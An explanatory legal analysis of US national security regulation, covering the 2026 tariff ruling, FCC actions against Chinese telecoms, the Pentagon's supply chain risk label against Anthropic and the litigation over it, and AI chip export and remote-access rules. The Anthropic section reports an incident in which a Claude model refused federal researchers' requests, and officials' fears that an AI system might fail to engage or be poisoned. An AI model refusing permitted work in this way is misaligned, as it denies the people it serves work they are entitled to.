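The six then disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine:

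- Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied it. They pointed out that no President had used the act for tariffs in nearly 50 years, and that the government itself linked the tariffs to $15 trillion in trade agreements.
- Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought normal interpretation was enough. Justice Jackson also relied on committee reports, which describe a power to freeze and control foreign property.

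Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, arguing that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and in 1975 an appeals court upheld it under an older law with the same wording. Congress copied that wording into the 1977 act. The majority replied that one cautious decision by a lower court had not settled what the words meant.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counted four opinions that embrace the major questions doctrine, each in a different way. The difference between Gorsuch's and Barrett's views matters for drafting statutes. Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress, so a law must grant an extraordinary power in clear words. Barrett treats it as part of reading words in context and would accept less obvious clues that Congress meant to grant the power.

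### Does the doctrine apply to national security?

Justice Kavanaugh argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to laws on foreign affairs, even when the government claims enormous power. He had taken this position on national security and foreign policy the year before, in the FCC subsidy case. One of his reasons is that the doctrine reinforces the nondelegation rule, which courts have applied very lightly to foreign affairs. In 1936, in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. The Court wrote that Congress must often give the President more freedom in foreign affairs than it could in domestic ones.

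Kavanaugh's other reason is that Congress probably intends its security laws to be broad, because nobody can predict the next foreign crisis. He thinks a judge who demands more precise wording would defeat that choice. If Congress regrets it, members can amend the law or refuse to fund the policy.

Roberts accepted that Congress may want to give the President flexibility on national security. But the President had no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so Roberts saw no reason to presume that Congress had used vague language to give away its power to tax. He also rejected an exception for emergencies, quoting an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

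Gorsuch agreed that the doctrine may have less force where the President and Congress share a power, as they do over the armed forces. He read *Curtiss-Wright* narrowly because that law covered one class of goods and two countries, and required the President to make a finding about peace. He also doubted that judges could draw a clear line around foreign affairs. The Court had applied the doctrine to laws on power plant emissions and a pandemic, though both deal with global problems. Kavanaugh replied that Gorsuch's test, which asks whether the President has independent power, would be chaotic to apply.

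Thomas had a separate theory that would make the dispute almost irrelevant. In his view, the nondelegation rule protects only life, liberty and property, and importing goods is a privilege, so Congress could give the President nearly all its power over foreign trade. No other justice joined that opinion. Gorsuch answered that the Constitution lists the powers of Congress without dividing them in this way.

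The question remains open because three justices rejected Kavanaugh's exception, at least for tariffs, three accepted it, and three did not need to decide. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that this lack of a majority affects what the decision means for every later case.

For ordinary export controls, the more important point may be one on which the six justices in the majority agreed. The emergency act expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" exports, and the majority did not question that power. Kagan wrote that import quotas and quarantines fit the act well. Kavanaugh doubted that the opinion of Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett could spare quotas, since they can have even larger economic effects than tariffs. Kagan's argument is stronger on the text, because a quota restricts trade without raising a tax, but it does not settle how those three justices would rule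 on a quota that covered most imports.

### "Public interest" and Chinese telecoms companies

The FCC has regulated extensively for security under statutory terms that do not mention it. Much of its power under the Communications Act of 1934 depends on the "public interest" or on "public convenience and necessity". Congress did name the national defence among the reasons for creating the FCC, along with the safety of life and property.

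In 2019 the FCC barred companies from spending Universal Service Fund subsidies on equipment from suppliers it judged a threat to national security, initially naming the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Huawei argued that the FCC had no authority to make national security judgements, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Huawei Technologies USA v. FCC* (2021). The court held that the FCC could consider network security when deciding how to spend money in the public interest. The judges would have set the rule aside if the FCC had been acting as a "junior-varsity" (second-team) State Department, but they thought the risks of telephone equipment were within its expertise.

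The second case concerned China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, which had held permission to carry calls to and from the United States for about two decades. In 2021 the FCC revoked that permission on the recommendation of the Justice Department and other agencies. It found that the Chinese government could control the company and use its access to spy on or disrupt American communications. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *China Telecom (Americas) Corp. v. FCC* (2022). The company mainly disputed the evidence and objected to the lack of a live hearing. It said little about the older question of whether "public convenience and necessity" includes defence against a foreign state.

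There is a good argument that the FCC stretched its statute. "Public interest" could cover almost any policy, and a company that read the 1934 Act would not learn that its choice of supplier might cost it a subsidy. But the Supreme Court has limited the phrase. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), it held that "public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the particular law, so an energy regulator could not use it to ban job discrimination generally. The FCC has a better case than that regulator did because defence is one of the 1934 Act's stated purposes.

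The Fifth Circuit relied on *Chevron*, so a court today would have to decide the Huawei question for itself. The FCC would still have a strong argument, and *Loper Bright* did not reopen earlier decisions merely because they relied on *Chevron*. Congress also removed much of the uncertainty in 2020 by expressly barring federal subsidies for listed equipment.

Statutory definitions can limit an agency even when it cites national security. In 2024 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, partly on national security grounds, which would have let it regulate internet providers much more closely. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the order because the court read the Act's definitions differently.

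### Do the same words give more power on security grounds?

National security grounds probably give regulators somewhat more room than public safety grounds. Before 2026, the Supreme Court had applied the major questions doctrine only to laws on domestic matters, several of which protected health. When it first considered a law on foreign threats, only three justices used the doctrine. Both Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters would relax it where the President has powers of his own, though Gorsuch would do so in far fewer cases. Judges also readily accepted the FCC's view that "public interest" includes national security.

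A security purpose gives officials a limited advantage, because it seems to help most when they use a familiar kind of power in a new setting. The FCC already decided who could receive subsidies and operate networks, and it added security as a reason to refuse, whereas the tariffs needed a different kind of power.

The advantage should also be smaller inside the United States, because the argument for generous reading depends largely on the President's own role in foreign affairs, which gives him little authority over domestic business. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike he feared would interrupt the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. An agency that wants to license a civilian product for sale to Americans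 would therefore gain little from the word "security" unless Congress had also given it power over domestic sales.

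## How courts review safety findings and security findings

A company can accept that an agency has a power and still challenge how the agency used it. Courts then look at what the agency knew, whether it followed the required steps, and whether the evidence supports its reasons. They rarely decide for themselves whether a chemical is dangerous or a supplier is a threat. Congress has made this kind of review much easier to get against a safety regulator than against an export official.

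### Challenging a safety rule

When an agency makes a safety rule, it bases its decision on a written file called the *administrative record*, which contains the proposal, the studies behind it, the public comments and the agency's replies. Judges generally review only that file, so an agency can't defend a rule with evidence it finds after someone sues.

Under the chemicals law, "any person" may ask a federal appeals court to review an EPA rule within 60 days, although the Constitution also requires the challenger to show a real injury. Companies that must pay to comply with a rule can therefore sue, and so can people who think it protects them too little. Nuclear licences are harder to challenge. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas and a local landowning company could not challenge the licence for a nuclear waste storage site because neither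 had become a party to the Commission's licensing proceeding.

Most challengers argue that a decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the default test in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). An agency fails this test if, for instance, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives a reason that contradicts its own evidence. The leading case concerns a 1981 decision by the federal highway safety agency to scrap a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency reasoned that drivers would detach the belts, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone, so the Supreme Court sent the decision back in 1983.

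Some safety statutes, including the workplace and chemicals laws, set a stricter standard by requiring "substantial evidence" in the record as a whole. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit threw out most of EPA's ban on asbestos, a known carcinogen, partly because EPA had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives.

Judges defer more to safety agencies when the science is uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when licensing reactors, that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Court reasoned that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science.

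### Challenging an export control

ECRA closes most of these routes by exempting functions under the Act from the APA's main provisions on public comment, hearings and court review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). There are exceptions, such as the comment process for emerging technologies, but an Ohio fermenter maker that receives an unreasonable is-informed letter cannot ask a judge to set it aside as arbitrary and capricious.

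A company can still claim that BIS plainly exceeded its statute (an *ultra vires* claim). *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. In July 2020 BIS put Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, on the Entity List over the alleged forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The company denied the allegation and argued that ECRA's provision on listing foreign parties refers to a paragraph about weapons, terrorism and military threats, which does not mention human rights.

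That reading of the provision is reasonable, and in an ordinary case the judges would have had to decide whether it was the best one. Because this was an ultra vires case, the company instead had to show that BIS had violated a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition. The D.C. Circuit found no such prohibition, since ECRA names human rights among its aims and gives officials a general power to carry out the Act. It upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the listing while the case continued.

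Courts can also still hear constitutional claims, and the most useful is usually a claim under *due process*, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that before designating two organisations with a presence in the United States as terrorist, the State Department should normally have notified them, shown them its unclassified evidence and let them reply in writing. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the court applied similar reasoning to a Chinese-owned company that the President had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon.

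In both cases the government could keep its classified evidence from the company. Due process also covers only those the Constitution protects, so a foreign buyer with no property or presence in the United States has little basis for a due process claim.

Congress left some security decisions subject to the APA. In 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies, citing its investment in 5G and AI and an award the Chinese state had given its founder. A federal judge reviewed that evidence under the APA, found it inadequate and blocked the listing. No judge reviewed the evidence about Changji Esquel's factory in this way.

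### The Pentagon labels Anthropic a risk

The best recent test of judicial deference on security involves Anthropic, an American AI company. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude AI models since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet do the first reliably. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without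 restrictions.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the label on social media and forbade any company doing business with the military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal papers followed on 3 March and cited two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in a California trial court on 9 March.

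### What the California court found

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute.

The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn statements that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before deployment. The government offered no contrary evidence.

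The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, but conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin held that the definition covers "covert acts or hacks", and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms does neither. She also objected to a "breathtakingly broad" reading that would make the limits on the Secretary meaningless. Her reasoning resembles the major questions doctrine, though she didn't mention it.

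The Pentagon admitted procedural errors but called them harmless. Before using section 3252, the Secretary must determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and must tell Congress which measures he considered. Hegseth repeated the statute's wording, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any alternative. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead. Judge Lin refused to treat the errors as harmless because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

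The judge also found that the stated reason was a pretext. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract. The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the company was essential to national security.

Anthropic's free speech claim succeeded for related reasons. Judge Lin held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance", and Michael had written that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. But the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone raising a supply chain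 concern.

On due process, she relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. She reasoned that because Anthropic had lost its reputation and its right to compete for federal work, the government owed it notice and a chance to reply before acting, unless there was real urgency. The Pentagon had shown no urgency, and it could not justify the lack of notice by a need for secrecy because it had filed its entire record on the public docket.

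Section 3252 might have let the Pentagon avoid court review, because it bars review of certain actions when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons. Lawfare argued, however, that Anthropic had several ways to get around this bar.

The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth bar military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Judge Lin rejected a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

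### What the D.C. Circuit found

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such an order weighs the harm of waiting and does not decide who is right. The court also agreed to speed up the case.

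The D.C. Circuit decided the merits of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026 and upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao joined it.

The ruling depended largely on the wording of FASCSA, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the supplier's motive does not matter.

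The majority also gave the same evidence more weight than Judge Lin had. It cited an incident at a federal agency where Claude had refused researchers' requests, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Lin had noted that the refusals involved the ordinary commercial model, which Anthropic had worked to fix, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon it did not object to the operation. Katsas thought officials could still reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

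The two courts also disagreed on the remaining issues, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* report.

| Issue | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Less intrusive measures | The Pentagon never discussed any | The Pentagon had sufficiently shown that none was available |
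| Skipped procedures | Not harmless | Harmless |
| Free speech | Retaliation for public criticism | A response to the refusal of a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic needed notice and a chance to reply first | Prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision were enough |

These four disagreements arose partly because Judge Lin was also reviewing the President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which were broader and more openly hostile than the FASCSA designation, and partly because the D.C. Circuit deferred more. The different definitions of supply chain risk do not explain any of them. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that judges should resolve ambiguity in the government's favour because of the security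 concerns. *Loper Bright* would normally bar courts from resolving ambiguity that way, but it rests on the APA, and Congress wrote a separate review provision for FASCSA.

Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the Act for threats such as foreign sabotage, and she warned that contractors would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.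 That record is better evidence of how the court tends to act than of who is right on FASCSA.

The government appealed Judge Lin's temporary March order in California, and the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Judge Lin made the block permanent in August. For now, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain but may not enforce the wider ban.

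### Must the military be able to trust a critical supplier?

The government's case does not depend on showing that Anthropic is an enemy. An AI company shapes its model's behavior through training, and nobody can yet inspect a model and list everything it will refuse. If the company also objects to some lawful military uses, a commander cannot be sure the model will work when lives depend on it. At the May hearing, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

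In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts Judge Lin's point that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

The government conceded that the worry about hidden behaviour applies to every AI supplier. A company that states its limits openly is arguably less likely to surprise a commander than one that does not. Testing also reduces the risk, although it may miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation.

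Neither court questioned that the Pentagon can stop buying a product it doesn't trust. The Pentagon said that its ordinary purchasing powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, when another company builds Claude into something it sells to the military. Judge Lin answered that Michael had never mentioned this problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include ordinary Claude. The Pentagon may therefore have had a sound reason for using a special power, but it did not write that reason down in time.

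This argument supports keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but it does not support barring an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for payroll, which Hegseth's order did on its face.

### What a regulator must put in the record

Whether an agency relies on public safety or national security, it should gather its evidence before it decides. Apart from one vendor's report of 26 February, everything the Pentagon offered to support its label dated from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit. Judge Lin inferred that officials had written the file to justify a decision already announced. Michael's memorandum, though only four pages long, would have been more credible if he had finished it before Hegseth posted the announcement.

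The record must then connect a fact to each part of the statutory test. In a safety case, those facts are mostly about the product or substance being regulated. OSHA lost the benzene case because it had not shown a significant risk at the existing exposure limit. A security regulator usually needs facts about a person or organisation, such as who controls a company and what it has done. Under section 3252, the Pentagon needed some reason to think Anthropic would covertly commit sabotage, but it offered only a dispute over contract terms. It had less to show under FASCSA's broader definition.

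If the statute requires it, the agency should also explain why a milder measure would not work. EPA failed to do this when it regulated asbestos, and the Pentagon failed to do it when it invoked section 3252. If the Pentagon had included a paragraph saying that cancelling its own contract would leave Claude inside contractors' software, Judge Lin would have had an explanation to defer to.

Safety and security findings require different procedures. A safety agency usually has to answer the important public comments and publish its studies. A security agency can often skip public comment and keep classified evidence secret, but it should give the target its unclassified reasons and time to reply. If it cannot wait for a reply, it should record the harm that waiting would cause. The Ninth Circuit has accepted, for example, that a suspected terrorist group might move its money if the government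 warned it before freezing its accounts. The official named in the rules should sign the assessment unless the agency changes the rules first.

ECRA's exemption from APA review makes these habits less urgent for BIS, but they still matter because courts often look beyond the official record when they hear constitutional claims. Judge Lin, for example, considered a declaration about the February meeting and Michael's email about a deal, neither of which the Pentagon had put in its record.

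## Applying the grounds to chips, clusters and cloud computing

The United States regulates AI chips on national security grounds, almost entirely through export controls. BIS uses ECRA to decide which chips may go abroad and to whom. Since November 2026 it has also used ECRA to restrict who may rent time on those chips in foreign data centres. An American company needs no federal licence to buy the same chips for a data centre in Ohio.

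### How the chip formula works

BIS needs a measure that separates AI chips from the chips in dishwashers and still works when a manufacturer releases a new model. It uses *total processing performance* (TPP), which the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines as twice the chip's peak multiply-accumulate rate, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the work of running a neural network. The rate is doubled because BIS counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Many AI chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length keeps the score roughly the same whichever speed the manufacturer quotes.

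The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, can do about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. BIS counts in trillions, so:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The main licence threshold for data-centre chips is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that, so an exporter needs a licence to send one to China.

A single threshold would be easy to get round. The first version of the rule, from October 2022, also set a limit on how fast chips exchange data, and Nvidia complied by selling versions with slower connections in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with one for performance density, which is roughly total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). The new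 test catches small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

Both tests measure arithmetic. An H200 scores 15,832 whether its owner forecasts the weather with it or designs missiles.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send these chips to China under a *presumption of denial*, meaning that officials normally refused them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, as does the MI325X (TPP 20,919) from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival.

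The presumption of denial still applies to more powerful chips, to shipments to China from a third country, and to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. To get case-by-case review, an exporter must meet these conditions:

- *American buyers first.* The sale must not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- *Volume.* The total computing power of that model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
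- *End use.* The chips may not go to a military, military-intelligence or weapons user, and no such user may have remote access to them.
- *Renting.* The buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
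- *Security and testing.* The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

BIS relied on ECRA's general power over exports, its power to require licences, and its exemption from public notice and comment. The rule took effect on the day BIS published it.

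The conditions on military users and remote access plainly serve the security ground. The first two conditions protect American customers from a shortage, and their best support is ECRA's policy of keeping the country's technological lead. BIS also used that policy to justify loosening the control, saying this was necessary to "ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie trace this flexibility to a deeper fault. They argue that Washington never defined the AI weapons it wanted to prevent, so nothing stopped officials from moving the chip threshold when commercial priorities changed. That is also a fair criticism of ECRA, which sets no numerical threshold for a "significant contribution to the military potential". But flexibility also lets officials tighten a control quickly, as BIS did ten months later.

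A reported payment to the government further complicates the stated reason. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, describes the government as clearing the H200 sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The January rule does not mention this payment. ECRA forbids BIS to charge a fee for a licence, so the government would need another legal basis to collect the payment.

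The rule has so far led to little trade. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 sales to China. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. That list has its own legal test, so the approvals did not necessarily break the January conditions, but they show how differently two departments can judge the same buyer.

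### Renting restricted chips abroad

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. *Remote access* means using a chip or a model over a network without receiving the hardware or the weights, and cloud companies sell it by the hour. In the early 2020s, as BIS tightened its China rules, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips, and many of their customers were Chinese.

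BIS had long treated renting out computing capacity as outside its rules. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that a company providing such capacity was not exporting anything, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives results, but the provider transfers no hardware, software or technology.

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later and is open for comment until January 2027. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows is providing, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

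| Chip | TPP | Case-by-case review for China? | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | No | 334 |

The National Law Review worked out the figures in the last column. The threshold is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips on which a leading developer may train a model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let a customer import more than twice the threshold amount of computing power each year without a licence.

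The seller must also know who its data-centre customer serves, and BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's screening records, including who owns each customer. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers a data centre that trains or supplies models for a restricted company, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by having someone else do the training.

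The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", software that suggests products or videos, if the exporter reports the arrangement. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers them likely smuggling routes. Most American-owned data centres there are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS each month.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS justified the rule on security grounds, citing the use of advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure and upset military balances. The rule's legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which BIS implements through the Export Administration Regulations. The main dispute is whether ECRA authorizes the rule.

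WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, questions whether the statute supports every part of the rule. It notes that BIS had lobbied for a bill that would give the agency power over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed one, and that Congress has not passed the bill.

BIS's best argument is that ECRA treats a change of use within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", so a data centre makes such a transfer when it switches its chips from a permitted use to a forbidden one. On that reading, BIS is still regulating a chip and what its owner does with it, as it does when it stops a fermenter from going to a weapons programme.

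This argument works well for new shipments. Sending an H200 to Malaysia is an export under any interpretation, and BIS has long made export licences depend on the expected use. The argument is weaker for data centres that already have the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. Those operators have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, although they have changed neither the use nor the user. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

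BIS also claims that some rentals of computing power were already illegal. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. BIS now reads this to include a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, and has invited past violators to report themselves. But for years it had told the industry that renting out computing capacity was not covered, and in 2025 it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A company that BIS fined for rentals before November 2026 could argue that it had no fair warning, a due process claim that ECRA does not remove.

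A challenge to the new rule itself would be harder. A data centre operator would probably have to meet the "clear and mandatory" test that the textile company Changji Esquel failed, and ECRA contains no clear and mandatory prohibition on regulating cloud services.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law, and by early December 2026 it was close to doing so. All the main bills are based on national security.

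The *Remote Access Security Act*, which BIS wanted, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment if a foreign use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House has passed the bill, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), but it is not law.

The *Chip Security Act* would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips after export. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, which weakens the claim that tracking may be impossible.

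As introduced, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* would make the Commerce Department notify congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing certain chip sales, so that Congress could block a sale by joint resolution. The President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to stop a sale the President wanted. A House committee approved the bill in January by 42 votes to 2.

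Members have since rewritten it, and accounts of the new version differ. Lau and colleagues report a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes a block of at least 18 months on chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. She also reports that the bill would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. That restriction might give BIS some of the authority that WilmerHale thinks it lacks, even if the Remote Access Security Act advances no further.

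The sponsors want to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported on 4 December that the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed. Negotiators had not released the final text, and the White House could still ask for changes. In 2025 Nvidia led a White House-backed lobbying effort that kept the Gain AI Act out of the defence bill. The act would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, much as the first condition of the January 2026 rule now does.

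A statutory ban would take the decision away from BIS, which could no longer license Blackwell chips under a loose standard. The Business Times sees this as the main advantage, because a future president could not trade the controls away in a negotiation. The best argument against the bills, which the article also gives, is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected market in which to improve its own chips. ECRA directs officials to consider such effects, but a fixed ban would leave them less room to respond if the argument proved right.

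### A supply law as the basis for reporting

The November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed in Texas has not left the country. The main federal attempt to monitor domestic computing relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to help the government get the goods it needs for defence.

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, initially those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the training and the model weights, who held the weights, and what they found in *red-teaming*, or attempts to make a model misbehave. The reporting requirement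 also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 review by the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces these duties mainly to section 705 of the Act. That section lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the Act. BIS normally uses it to survey industries that the military depends on, and had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994.

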